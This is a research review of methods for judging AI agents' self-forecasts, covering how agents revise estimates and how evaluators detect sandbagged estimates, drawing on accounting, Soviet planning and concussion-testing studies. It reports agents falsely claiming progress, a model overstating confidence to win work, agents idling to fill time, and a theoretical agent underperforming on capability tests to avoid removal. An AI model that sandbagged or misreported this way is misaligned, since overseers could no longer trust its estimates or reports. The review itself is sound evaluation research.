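These results show that current models can combine a known prior with known evidence almost perfectly, but a working agent rarely has either. For example, nobody tells a coding agent how much more often an error message appears in failed runs than in successful ones. The ProteinWorld prompt also supplies the original prior and the full history each time, so the model can calculate its answer from scratch. FutureSim agents had to revise existing forecasts, and a model that is excellent at calculating an answer from scratch might still be poor at revising one.

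Filbry and colleagues also tested models on Twenty Questions, a game about guessing an animal. No table gives the probability of each answer for a given animal, so the reference is based on the model's own judgements. The test therefore checks only whether the model is consistent with itself, and a model that wrongly believed whales were fish could pass.

A separate test checked whether models' forecasts obey basic rules of probability. When asked in separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass on a certain date, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. With separate conversations, such contradictions appeared in more than half of scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule, compared with 10% of the 30 test scenarios in a single conversation. Evaluators who collect the estimates before and after an event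 in separate conversations could therefore see apparent revisions that have nothing to do with the event.

### When no posterior can be computed

For real-world questions, a crowd of human forecasters can serve as a rougher reference. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tests six small models on Metaculus questions with and without a news item, and compares each model's revision with the change in the crowd's forecast over the same period. The best model moved in the same direction as the crowd, or stayed still when the crowd did, in only 35% of the 1,613 pairs of questions and news items. The models generally moved too little.

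Yuan and colleagues judged revisions against the crowd rather than the final outcome to avoid penalising justified uncertainty. This is a good reason when judging a single revision, but over many questions a proper scoring rule still favours honest uncertainty.

The comparison with the crowd may also exaggerate how little the models respond. The models saw only the title and headline of one article, while the crowd could have seen everything published since the question opened. The models also answered on a ten-point scale, while any movement by the crowd counted as a change. If the crowd moved from 60% to 62%, a model that agreed exactly would probably give the same whole number twice and be marked wrong. When Yuan and colleagues asked only whether the forecast should rise, fall or stay the same, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time.

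### Planted disturbances

*EmbodiedMonitor* tests how agents respond when something goes wrong during a task. Eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each attempted the same 100 tasks in a simulated building, such as cleaning a stain and then sitting down. The simulator could cause 17 kinds of disturbance, such as making the agent drop the mop or stop walking too early, or turning the lights back on. The agent usually received no error message, so it had to notice the change in its next camera image or in a written record of nearby objects.

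At each step, the agent listed the requirements it expected to have met by the end and gave its confidence that the list was exactly right. A list counted as accurate only if it exactly matched the requirements the agent had met by the end.

The agents changed their lists in 12.5% of adjacent pairs of reports. When they did, average accuracy rose by 36.4 to 58.7 percentage points, depending on the model. Of the unchanged lists, 90.9% predicted complete success, so in about 80% of all adjacent pairs the agent predicted complete success both times.

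False reports of progress were associated with worse forecasts. In one run, a disturbance made the agent drop a piece of bread. The agent saw its empty hand and reported that it had eaten the bread, which was in plain view on the floor. When agents falsely reported progress but left their forecasts unchanged, their confidence still rose on average, though by less than after real progress. When a false report coincided with a revised forecast, predicted completion rose by an average of 30.6 points and accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

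*EmbodiedMonitor* interprets this as errors about single steps spreading to the forecast of the outcome. That is plausible, but the agent gave both answers in the same response, so a misread image could have caused both errors directly. The finding still shows that an agent can revise in response to something that never happened, and that counting revisions would reward this.

The published figures don't isolate the effect of the disturbances either. Nearly half the runs (49.1%) had none, and many revisions probably followed the agents' own mistakes. The design would allow a cleaner comparison, however, because the simulator triggered a disturbance with a probability of 80% at each step where one was possible. The steps where it didn't trigger one form a random control group, so comparing revisions after steps with and without a disturbance would show how the agents responded to the disturbances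 themselves.

Random disturbances also affect some agents more than others by chance. *When Tools Fail* (2026) avoids this by choosing the fault for each task in advance. For example, a tool might always return a "not found" error, or a plausible but wrong answer. If the agent could use any of several tools, the fault applies to whichever it tries first. Every agent therefore receives the same faulty response, even if it takes a different route.

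### Splitting revisions by what was visible

The accuracy gains in *EmbodiedMonitor* can't show whether the agents were updating or tracking. An agent could predict complete success until the result contradicts it, then copy the result. Every forecast it revised would go from wrong to right, a gain of 100 points with no foresight. If 45% of an agent's revisions were of this kind and the rest did nothing for accuracy, its average gain would be 45 points, well within the reported range.

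An agent with real foresight could have the same average:

| Agent | Revisions after the result was visible | Revisions before the result was visible | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly tracking | 45%, gaining 100 points | 55%, gaining 0 points | 45 points |
| Mostly updating | 12%, gaining 100 points | 88%, gaining 37.5 points | 45 points |

Evaluators should therefore split revisions at the reveal point and report the two groups separately. In the simulated building, an agent with one action left and two unmet requirements that each need an action has already failed and can see that it has. If it drops a requirement from its forecast at that point, it is tracking. It may be updating if it makes the same revision with six actions left, after finding that the object it needs is probably out of reach.

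The reveal point must depend on what the agent could see, not on the simulator's hidden record, which would include events outside the camera's view, such as a mop falling.

Estimates revised before the reveal point still have to beat the baseline for the last visible result. Evaluators should also include the steps at which the agent received relevant evidence but didn't revise. Otherwise, an agent could look good by revising only when the evidence was overwhelming, as on the 46 FutureSim questions.

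The split works better with probabilities than with lists. An agent that still expects complete success but lowers its confidence from 95% to 55% has made a large revision without changing its list. If it then drops a requirement from the list, its confidence applies to a different prediction and is no longer its estimate of the chance of completing the whole task. Asking the agent for the probability of complete success at every step avoids both problems.

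### An event that changes the odds

An evaluator can test updating directly by planting an event that changes the agent's chance of success without deciding the outcome. In a coding task, for instance, the evaluator could disable the agent's usual test command while keeping the hidden tests and the budget the same. The agent could still write a correct patch, but would have more trouble checking it.

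The experiment has four steps:

1. Save the complete state of a run while the outcome is still open.
2. Make two copies, and plant the event in one of them.
3. Let the agent continue in each copy until it would have noticed the event, then save both states and ask for an estimate in each.
4. Restart the agent many times from each saved state, without asking for estimates, and record how often it succeeds.

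Suppose the agent succeeds in 60% of restarts without the event and 30% with it, so its estimate should be 30 points lower in the copy with the event. If it estimates 82% without the event and 70% with it, the difference is only 12 points, or 40% of the correct change. Its estimate without the event is also 22 points too high. The experiment therefore measures the weak revision separately from the original overconfidence.

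The size of the correct response depends partly on where the agent starts, because an estimate near 0 or 1 has less room to move. Measuring both the agent's change and the correct change in log-odds reduces this problem. On that scale, the agent's change was 53% of the correct one.

The copy without the event is necessary because estimates can change between runs even without new evidence. In *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), researchers added a fake news article to the material a forecasting system read. When the original stock forecast disagreed with the article, the new forecast switched to the article's side in 82% of cases. But 17% of these forecasts also switched when the researchers reran the system without the article. The article therefore had a large effect, though smaller than the 82% suggests.

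In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) applied the same restart method as Shen and colleagues' coding experiment to simulated robots, running 128,340 continuations. They started with four per state and increased this to 16 where the result was close to their cut-off. Before trusting the results, they turned off the random variation and checked that a restored run repeated the original exactly.

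The results also show why restarts must give the agent the same options as the original run. Of 66 failed runs in one setting, 14 included a state from which the robot had at least an even chance of succeeding if it carried on. The number of such runs rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery move.

Small differences in success rates are hard to measure. A pilot in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) used 12 saved states and ran Qwen3-8B 32 times for each recovery action. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers couldn't determine for any state whether verifying the information was among the best actions.

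Testing for updating requires less precision for each state, because evaluators can average over many states. With 32 restarts from each copy, the 30-point difference in the example has a standard error of about 12 points. Averaging over 20 similar but independent states reduces the standard error to about 3 points and takes 1,280 restarts in total.

A correct average response could still come from a simple rule, such as "subtract 30 points when a command fails". To test for this, evaluators can plant the same event at different times. Losing the test command might lower an agent's chance of success by 5 points early in a run, when it has time to find a replacement, and by 55 points just before it submits a difficult patch. A fixed rule would subtract 30 points both times, while an agent that understood the event's importance would lower its estimate much more for the later loss. The baseline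 should include the number of steps left, so that an agent doesn't get credit just for knowing that late problems are worse.

Evaluators should also plant harmless events that look bad, such as a warning about an outdated library, and helpful events, such as a working example of the function the agent needs. The warning should leave the estimate roughly unchanged, and the example should raise it. If the test included only damaging events, an agent that lowers its estimate after any surprise would pass.

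## Detecting deliberately misstated early estimates

An evaluator who knows what an agent should have estimated can measure the agent's error but not determine the reason for it. The reason matters because rescaling can correct an honest error, while a deliberate one may change once the agent learns how evaluators use its estimates.

A *sandbagged estimate* is one that an agent deliberately makes more pessimistic than its actual belief, so that its later results look better. This means giving a figure below what the agent believes when higher results are better, or above it for costs and times.

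### Other reasons for a low estimate

Suppose an agent states a 50% chance of success on a group of tasks. At least five explanations are possible:

| Explanation | Chance it believes | Chance it states | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagged estimate | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Honest pessimism | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Ignorance | 50% | 50% | 80% here, 20% on other tasks |
| Caution | 80% | 50% | 80% |
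| Deliberate underperformance | 80% if it tries | 50% | 50% |

The pessimistic agent underrates itself. The ignorant agent can't tell that these tasks are easy, so it estimates its average performance across all tasks. The cautious agent aims low because whoever asked for the estimate penalizes falling short more than doing better than promised. The underperforming agent does bad work on purpose, which is the usual meaning of "sandbagging" in AI safety. Its estimate matches its results, so it can't be detected with any forecasting score.

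Evaluators can't observe what an agent believes, but they can substitute the estimate that the same model gives for the same task when nothing depends on the answer. If the estimate falls when the agent stands to gain from a low one, and the information about the task hasn't changed, that is evidence of sandbagging. This method fails if training rewarded low estimates so consistently that the model gives them everywhere. Such a model may no longer believe that a higher estimate is right, but its users get equally inaccurate estimates.

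### Scoring rules that reward a bad start

Rewarding improvement over the first estimate gave the sandbagger the top rank in the earlier three-agent example, but a low first estimate doesn't always maximise the improvement. If the last estimate is always perfect, the improvement equals the first estimate's Brier score. On a task with a true 80% chance of success, an honest agent then expects an improvement of 0.16, while one that states 0 expects 0.8. If the true chance is 20%, stating 1 maximises the expected improvement, also at 0.8. An agent that maximises expected improvement therefore starts by predicting failure on the tasks it expects to pass and success on the tasks it expects to fail.

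If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, the upward and downward revisions cancel out, so a check for average drift finds nothing. The misstatement does show up in AUROC, which falls to 0.20. An agent that didn't know which tasks were easy couldn't rank them backwards so reliably.

Evaluators can also create the problem by using an agent's forecast as its target. Stevens (2002), in *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack*, studied this incentive in an experiment with accounting students. Each student set a production budget, B, then translated numbers into letters and produced A units. The pay in dollars was

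1.35 + 0.05 × (A − B) if A ≥ B, and 1.35 otherwise

A higher budget never increases the student's pay, so the most profitable budget is zero, however much the student expects to produce. An agent scored this way on the number of bugs it fixes would do best to forecast zero.

Praising an agent for beating its estimate applies the same formula informally. If users give better ratings when a job finishes in half the quoted time, developers who train a model on those ratings may unintentionally teach it to pad its time estimates.

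### The ratchet effect and Weitzman's scheme

Soviet planners faced this problem with factories. A manager who persuaded them that the factory could produce little would get a low target and an easy bonus. The planners also used current output to help set future targets, a practice known as the "ratchet principle". Weitzman (1980) explains in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* that managers then had to weigh the reward for doing well now against the higher targets that would follow.

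In an extreme case, this *ratchet effect* can cancel the reward for good work in every round but the last. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent one point for each bug it fixes above its target, takes away one for each bug below, and uses each round's result as the next round's target. Fixing one more bug earns a point now but loses a point in the next round. Over ten rounds, the agent's total score is the last result minus the first target, so the first nine results don't affect it.

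A reform that began in 1971 tried to stop factories from understating what they could produce. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analysed how it worked. The planners first propose a target and a bonus. The factory then chooses its own target, and three rates determine its final bonus:

- α is the reward for each unit of output above the factory's own target.
- β is the reward for each unit by which the factory raises its target above the planners' proposal. It loses the same amount for each unit by which it lowers the target.
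- γ is the penalty for each unit by which output falls short of the factory's target.

The scheme requires α < β < γ. Suppose an evaluator proposes a target of 50 bugs with a bonus of 100 points, and sets α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 3. An agent that knows it will fix exactly 60 bugs has these choices:

| Forecast | Bonus for the forecast | Adjustment after the result | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | +10 | 110 |
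| 60 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| 70 | 140 | −30 | 110 |

Forecasting honestly earns the most points. If the forecast is too low, each bug beyond it earns one point instead of two. If the forecast is too high, each missing bug deducts three points, more than the two it earned in advance.

An agent that is unsure of its result should report a particular quantile. Let P be the probability that it will reach its forecast. Raising the forecast by one unit earns β. It costs α if the agent still reaches the forecast, because one unit no longer counts as a surplus, and γ if the agent falls short. The agent should stop raising its forecast when the gain equals the expected cost:

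β = αP + γ(1 − P)

which gives

P = (γ − β) / (γ − α)

With rates of 1, 2 and 3, P is ½, so the agent should report its median. If it thinks all results from 40 to 80 bugs are equally likely, the best forecast is 60, with an expected score of 110. Forecasts of 50 and 70 each have an expected score of 107.5.

If the evaluator raises the penalty γ to 5, P becomes ¾ and the best forecast falls to 50. On average, the agent will then fix ten more bugs than it forecast, which looks like padding. But an evaluator who knows the rates can read the 50 as the agent's 25th percentile, and the forecast would rise if the agent expected to do better. Under Stevens' pay formula, the best budget is zero whatever the student expects, so the budget carries no information about those expectations. In Weitzman's terms, that formula has α = 0.05 and β = γ = 0, which breaks the required order.

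Weitzman also applies the scheme to contractors' cost estimates by treating lower cost as higher output. An agent would gain β for each token it cut from its forecast and α for each token it then used below that forecast, and lose γ for each token above it. With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 5, its best forecast is the budget it has a 75% chance of staying within.

Risk aversion lowers forecasts further. An evaluator who doesn't know how risk-averse an agent is can conclude only that the agent's chance of reaching its forecast is at least (γ − β)/(γ − α).

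The scheme doesn't remove the ratchet effect either. Weitzman's calculation assumes that the factory's managers care only about the current period. The reform weakened the effect by setting the rates for five years at a time. Evaluators of agents can avoid most of the effect by basing the proposed target on other models' results, which the agent doesn't control. The Brier score already rewards honest estimates of a single run's chance of success, so Weitzman's scheme is most useful for amounts that also serve as targets.

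### How much people pad their budgets

In Stevens' experiment, 52 students set budgets over five rounds under the pay formula that made a budget of zero most profitable. *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack* (Hobson, Mellon and Stevens, 2011) compared them with other students in the same experiment whose pay rewarded accurate budgets. In the final round, the first group's budgets were 41.1% below expected production, which was less than half of the possible padding, while the second group's were only 3.6% below.

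A student who expected to produce 20 units and padded the budget by 41.1% would earn a bonus of about 41 cents. The same student would have earned $1 by submitting a budget of zero and no bonus by submitting an honest one.

The instructions asked for truthful budgets, and both groups agreed afterwards that the firm wanted them. On average, even the students with an incentive to pad judged significant padding to be unethical. Disapproval may still have limited the padding, because Stevens found that students with stronger ethical concerns padded less. Students who were more concerned about their reputation also padded less, but this concern weakened when the manager had less information for detecting padding.

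Stevens describes similar restraint in earlier experiments. Participants in a 1988 experiment by Waller set budgets at an average of 80% of estimated performance, even though a budget of zero would have paid them the most. In a 1991 experiment, Chow and colleagues found that a minimum budget based on past performance reduced padding as much as pay that rewarded accuracy did.

AI agents may not share this restraint, but the experimental method still applies to them. Stevens assigned students to the pay formulas at random, so the gap between 41.1% and 3.6% shows the effect of the incentive without anyone having to judge whether a particular student was lying.

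### Baseline concussion tests

Athletes have a similar reason to score low on a first test. Many take a computerised test of memory, attention and reaction time before the season, and medical staff compare the results with those of a second test after a suspected concussion. An athlete with a low baseline can match it while still impaired, and may return to play too soon. ImPACT, the most widely used of these tests, automatically flags results that look invalid.

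To find out how well the flags work, researchers ask volunteers to do badly on purpose. Estimates of the detection rate vary:

- Raab, Peak and Knoderer (2019), in *Half of Purposeful Baseline Sandbaggers Undetected by ImPACT's Embedded Invalidity Indicators*, found that the flags caught 50% of 40 deliberate underperformers and none of 37 people in a control group.
- Schatz and Glatts (2013), in *Sandbagging Baseline Test Performance on ImPACT*, found that the flags caught 60% of volunteers who had no guidance on how to underperform and 75% of those who had coaching. Additional indicators raised these figures to 95% and 100%.
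- Gaudet and Weyandt (2017), in *Immediate Post-Concussion and Cognitive Testing (ImPACT)*, reviewed four such studies and put the overall detection rate at about 80%.

Flags also have innocent causes. Petrossian, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder as a Mediating Variable for Invalid Baseline Profiles*, list several, including misread instructions, tiredness and confusion between left and right. They studied 39,140 college athletes and military cadets, of whom 1.7% had invalid baselines. The odds of a valid result were 57% lower for those with an ADHD diagnosis. They recommend adjusting the thresholds for people with ADHD.

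Indicators that catch more sandbaggers can also flag many more people who are not sandbagging. Among 7,897 athletes aged 10 to 21 who took the test in ordinary conditions, the automatic flags marked 6.4% as invalid, while the additional indicators marked 47.6%. Many of these athletes were children who may have struggled with the test.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 athletes underperform on purpose. A check that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the others produces 59 flags, of which 40 are correct. A check that catches 95% but wrongly flags 45% of the others produces about 475 flags, and only one in ten is correct.

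Even a check that can't identify individual sandbaggers can give an upper limit on how common sandbagging is. If the flags catch half of deliberate underperformers, as in Raab and colleagues' trial, then at most 1.7% / 0.5 = 3.4% of the athletes and cadets were underperforming on purpose. This assumes that real sandbaggers are as easy to catch as volunteers told to underperform.

Evaluators of AI agents could test how well a check detects deliberately misstated estimates. They could tell some copies of an agent to understate their chances of success, give other copies no such instruction, and count how many in each group the check flags. The detection rate would be a rough guide, because agents that respond to an incentive may behave differently from agents that follow an instruction.

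### Deliberate underperformance in theory

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia et al., 2025) models an agent that does badly on the task itself. In a *bandit problem*, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain rewards. In the "survival" version, the agent can also be removed from the game.

In the paper's example, the agent takes 50 tests of dangerous capabilities. On each test it chooses one of five actions, whose average scores range from 2.4 to 78.4. Its goal is to score high, but evaluators remove it if its total reaches a threshold. If the total stays below that, the agent can then score freely for a further period.

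With 100 further steps, the later period is worth 100 × 78.4 = 7,840 points. Choosing the weakest action on one test loses the agent 78.4 − 2.4 = 76 points. Ignoring smaller effects, this is worthwhile if it raises the agent's chance of remaining by more than 76/7,840, or about one percentage point. In the ratchet effect, agents likewise accept a worse result now for better conditions later. In the simulations with a threshold of 1,000 points, the optimal agent used its best action for roughly the first five to ten tests and then mixed in weaker ones.

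Dyer and colleagues then tried to distinguish this agent from a genuinely incompetent one that always uses the weakest action. They calculated how probable each sequence of scores would be for each agent and took the ratio. This test separated the two almost perfectly with a threshold of 500 points, but it was almost useless with a threshold of 100 points and 100 further steps. A strict threshold forces the strategic agent to use the weakest action so often that its scores resemble the incompetent agent's.

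The test also requires the evaluator to know the strategic agent's plan and what honest incompetence would look like. These results come from theory and simulation, with no language model involved. Dyer and colleagues' model explains why a rational agent might underperform, but it doesn't show that current agents do.

Deliberately low estimates should be easier to detect than deliberate underperformance in one respect. If an agent understates its chances and then does its best, its success rate will exceed its estimates, whereas an agent that underperforms can make its results match its low estimates.

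### Checks for an agent's estimates

Evaluators can look for sandbagging in four ways, and each rules out different innocent explanations.

**Upward revision without new evidence.** The evaluator asks for an estimate twice, without the agent learning anything new about the task in between, and checks whether the second estimate is higher on average, as the sandbagger's was in the earlier example.

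An honest agent's estimate may also rise, because the agent thought about the task longer or because repeating the question changes its answers. Kim and colleagues found such drift on ordinary multiple-choice questions. To control for these effects, the evaluator can repeat the procedure with no reward for improvement and compare the two rises. If the agent reads code or sees a result between the estimates, the check can no longer distinguish sandbagging from honest pessimism that the evidence corrected.

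The evaluator gives separate copies of the agent the same task and changes only what each copy gains from its estimate. If the estimates consistently differ, the incentive, or the wording that describes it, affects the answer. Honest pessimism and ignorance would lower the estimate equally in every version.

A prompt's wording can cause false alarms. *CheatBench* (2026) includes a related test of whether models shift a probability towards the side that a user's stake or belief favours. Each model answers each of the 28 prompts 100 times. One prompt concerns an investment in AI. In an earlier screening, a mirrored version with a short seller, who profits when prices fall, also lowered every model's estimate. Part of the shift on that prompt may therefore come from a tendency to discourage the user's plan, whichever outcome the user hopes for.

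A second control prompt can separate sandbagging from the effect of a reward alone. An agent might state 70% with no stakes, 66% when offered a reward that doesn't depend on its estimate, and 55% when offered a reward for beating its estimate. Only the 11-point difference between the last two figures is evidence of sandbagging. The control must not suggest that the task is easier or harder, since an agent may take high stakes as a sign of difficulty.

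If an agent states a 30% chance of success but pays 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 on success, it is acting as if its chance were at least 50%. Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions about contracts largely fitted their stated probabilities, so it would be suspicious if an agent consistently bet as if its chances were much higher than it stated.

Caution usually produces a gap in the opposite direction. For example, *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports on auctions in which models planned their bids before making them. When Google's Gemma didn't tie its plan to the item's value, it bid an average of $6.05 below that value. It described about three quarters of these plans as cautious or conservative. An agent like this might refuse bets that its own estimate makes attractive. Accepting a bet on success is therefore stronger evidence than refusing a bet on failure, because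 a cautious agent would refuse both.

Inconsistency between an agent's stated beliefs and its actions can also cause false alarms. In *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), three open models stated their beliefs while playing simple games. On a scale where 0% means their moves matched those beliefs no more often than chance and 100% means full consistency, the models scored only 5% to 24%. A mismatch between one estimate and one bet is therefore weak evidence of deliberate misstatement. Offering bets on both success and failure also identifies agents that accept almost any bet.

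Evaluators can compare an agent's estimates with its record on similar tasks. Suppose an agent has solved 75 of 100 similar tasks but gives an average estimate of 45% on the next 40. If it then solves 30 of those 40, the same rate as before, the new tasks weren't unusually hard and the estimates were too low. This is only weak evidence that the agent misstated them deliberately, because a pessimistic agent would produce the same numbers. Before the results are in, the comparison can also wrongly flag an agent that has noticed that the new tasks are harder or that it has fewer tools.

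Chow and colleagues' experiment suggests that using the record as a minimum for future estimates might reduce padding. But the ratchet effect returns if the agent's score depends on exceeding that minimum.

The checks are more convincing together. An agent that has succeeded on 75% of similar tasks might estimate its chance of success at 74% with no stakes and 72% with an irrelevant reward, but 45% when it is rewarded for beating its estimate. If it would also pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it succeeds, then pessimism, ignorance and task difficulty are poor explanations for the low estimate. The agent may still have understood the reward as a reason for caution, which the evaluator can test by explicitly rewarding accuracy.

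### Do agents misstate their own chances?

There is little direct evidence that agents deliberately give pessimistic estimates of success, cost or time. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) describes the closest experiment, in which a language model instead overstated its chances. The experimenters told the model its true chance of success on each task and let it report either high or low confidence. The model earned a fee whenever a simulated user gave it the task, whether or not it succeeded. The user saw the result only after delegating, so a failure could lose the model future work.

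Because the model already had the correct probability, poor self-knowledge can't explain its false reports. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, but understated its confidence on only about 2% of the tasks it would probably complete.

Arghal and colleagues then gave the model real multiple-choice maths questions without telling it its chances. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points outside the game and by 19.2 points inside it. Its confidence also became less useful for spotting errors in the game, as the average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9. Lowering every estimate by the same amount wouldn't restore that difference.

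In their theory, this game seldom rewards a low report, because understating helps an agent only if the user takes low confidence to be at least as good a sign as high confidence. Honest agents report high confidence on easy tasks, so the user can interpret the reports this way only if she thinks that dishonest agents outnumber honest ones. Even then, the dishonest agents must also overstate their chances on some hard tasks. Arghal and colleagues therefore show that a model will misreport a known probability when it gains from doing so, but they do not show that it will start low to make its later results look better.

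Most errors in ordinary evaluations are also the opposite of what sandbagging would produce. Kaddour and colleagues' agents greatly overestimated their chances, and Lin and colleagues' agents underestimated their remaining costs more often than they overestimated them. Agents in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's study did overestimate their running times, but an honest error could explain that. These studies weren't designed to reward a bad first estimate, so they can't show how agents would respond to such a reward.

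A small change to Arghal and colleagues' experiment would test this directly. Researchers could tell a model that its chance of success is 80%, then reward some copies for the accuracy of their first estimate and others for improving on it. If only the second group gave a first estimate below 80%, the incentive would be the likely cause. The model couldn't have been honestly mistaken about its chances, because it had been told them.

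## When the agent's own actions change the outcome

An agent can make its estimate come true without any foresight because, unlike a weather forecaster, it can influence the outcome it predicts. If it predicts failure, it can fail on purpose by giving up. It can also stop early, stretch the work to fill the time it forecast, or drop a promising approach for an easier one with a more predictable result.

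The theory behind proper scoring rules assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that states this assumption openly.

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success if it tries. If it tries and honestly states 0.6, its expected Brier score is

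0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

If an agent gives up on a task and states a 0% chance of success, it gets a perfect Brier score of 0. An agent that optimized only for this score would therefore choose certain failure over an honest attempt.

An estimate the agent has already committed to can have the same effect. If the agent honestly stated 0.3 at the first step, failure now scores 0.09 and success 0.49, so it gets a better score by failing. If it stated 0.8, it gets a better score by succeeding.

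As with other deliberate underperformance, forecasting scores cannot detect when an agent gives up in this way. The damage appears only in the agent's success rate, which evaluators should compare with its success rate when its forecasts are not rewarded.

### Forecast times and requested times

The most relevant evidence on whether agents can make an estimate come true concerns running time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's AgentTime benchmark (October 2026) contains 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. Three agents forecast their running times and did the tasks in separate sessions with no time limit, so none could adjust its pace to match its forecast.

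In another experiment, they told the agents to work on each task "for a full" number of minutes or hours.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Typical forecast error | Typical error in following a requested time | Runs within 5% of the requested time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3.8× | 1.8× | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 2.9× | 1.2× | 63% |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 2.6× | 2.9× | 4% |

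All three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes, while their median running times were 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable. The forecasts increased with task length, so the agents weren't repeating one number. Each agent ran each task only once without a time limit, so chance variation accounts for some of the error, but it wouldn't explain why most forecasts were too high.

Astra was much better at meeting a requested time than at forecasting its own running time. If a user showed Astra its forecast and rewarded it for finishing on time, its typical error might fall from a factor of 2.9 to about 1.2 with no improvement in forecasting. Fable would probably gain little, because its running time depended mostly on the task. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Fable worked 1.9 times longer and Astra worked 12.1 times longer.

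The extra time rarely improved the work. For each agent, nearly two thirds of tasks had the same score at the longest requested time as at the shortest. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the records of 49 Astra runs that finished on time, excluding closed-book questions. In 11, the agent was still changing its result near the end or running a job it needed. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work, which may have been useful. In the other 14, it appeared to finish and then deliberately slept until the time was up. These were the only cases of sleeping among the 158 Astra runs they could classify.

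The sleeping runs show that an agent can fill time without working, but not that it does so to make a forecast come true, because the agent had no forecast to match in those sessions. It was told to work for a full period, and waiting is a poor but literal way to use up that time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also warn that sleeping isn't evidence that an agent is trying to evade monitoring. The high forecasts aren't evidence of a motive either, because the agents gained nothing from beating them.

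An earlier pilot came closer to testing whether forecasts influence the work. The agents had to print a time estimate as their first line and then do the task in the same session, with no reward for matching the estimate. GPT-5.5 forecast an average of 72 minutes and stopped after 17.5, so it didn't stretch its work to fit the forecast. Claude Opus 4.8 came closer, forecasting 99 minutes and taking 85, but its forecasts barely varied with the length of the run. For runs of less than 25 minutes, they were about as inaccurate as GPT-5.5's.

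Researchers could test this directly by assigning the forecasts at random. They could tell some copies of an agent that their forecast was 10 minutes and others that it was 30, and reward both groups for forecast accuracy. If the second group worked longer on the same tasks, the forecast would be affecting how long the agent works.

### Which questions can safely carry a reward

Economists face the same problem when they pay people for both a decision and a belief about that decision. In *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2025) give the example of someone answering a multiple-choice question who is unsure which option is right but certain that one is wrong. If a good forecast pays enough, the person can choose the option they are sure is wrong and confidently predict being wrong.

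Pęski and Stewart call a question *incentivizable* if some payment scheme makes the truthful answer the best one and leaves the best choice in the task unchanged. They prove that this is possible whenever the question is *aligned* with the task's payoff. Let u(a, θ) be the payoff from action a when the unknown state of the world is θ. An aligned question asks for the expected value of

γ(a) × [u(a, θ) + d(θ)] + κ(a)

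where γ(a) is a scale that isn't zero, κ(a) is a constant for each action, and d(θ) doesn't depend on the action. Questions that don't depend on the person's choice at all are also safe. For many problems, including typical multiple-choice questions with at least four options, no other question is.

Evaluators should ask an agent to estimate whatever they reward it for. If an agent earns one point for passing the hidden tests and nothing otherwise, its chance of passing equals its expected reward, so asking for that chance is aligned with the reward.

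The payment scheme matters too. The Brier score encourages giving up because a certain failure scores better than an uncertain success. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, a standard tool in experimental economics, avoids this. The agent states a probability r, and the evaluator draws a random number z between 0 and 1. If z is at most r, the agent wins a prize if its run succeeds. Otherwise, it wins the prize with probability z. An honest agent whose true chance is q wins with probability

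(1 + q²) / 2

This is 0.5 for an agent that gives up and 0.68 for one that tries with a 60% chance, so trying pays better.

Evaluators can average over z to get a fixed formula. With Y = 1 for success and 0 for failure, the payment is

rY + (1 − r²)/2 = ½ × [1 + Y − (r − Y)²]

The last term in the brackets is the Brier score, so the mechanism is equivalent to a Brier penalty plus a bonus for success equal to the largest possible penalty.

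Asking for the chance of passing a threshold can distort behaviour even under this mechanism. In one of Pęski and Stewart's examples, a test contains the same question four times, with four possible answers. The person taking it thinks the most likely answer has a 40% chance of being right. They earn the fraction of answers that are correct, plus the mechanism's payment for stating the chance of getting at least one right.

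Repeating the likeliest answer earns an expected 0.40 from the test and 0.58 from the forecast, for a total of 0.98. Giving four different answers guarantees exactly one correct answer, which earns 0.25 from the test and 1 from the forecast, for a total of 1.25. The forecast reward therefore makes the person do worse on the test. Similarly, if an agent earns a point for each requirement it meets, evaluators can safely reward its forecast of the number it will meet, but not its forecast of the chance of meeting at least eight.

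Evaluators can reward a test-taker's forecast of improvement between two halves of a test if the reward for the forecast is small enough. The test-taker could raise the expected improvement by failing the first half, but would lose more on the test than they could gain from the forecast.

Rewarding estimates during a run is harder. *Nondistortionary elicitation of beliefs in dynamic problems* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) studies two-period decisions, where a person acts, learns something and acts again. If the early actions can change the outcome, evaluators can safely reward only a question about the expected payoff in the first period, and they can't safely reward any informative question in the second.

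Rewarding an agent for accurate later estimates makes early information more valuable to it than the task alone would. Suppose an agent with a 60% chance of success has finished its work and could use tokens worth 0.1 points on a test that reveals the result but can't change it. Running the test would be a waste. But if the evaluator deducts the Brier score of the agent's next estimate, the test saves an expected 0.24 points, so the agent runs it.

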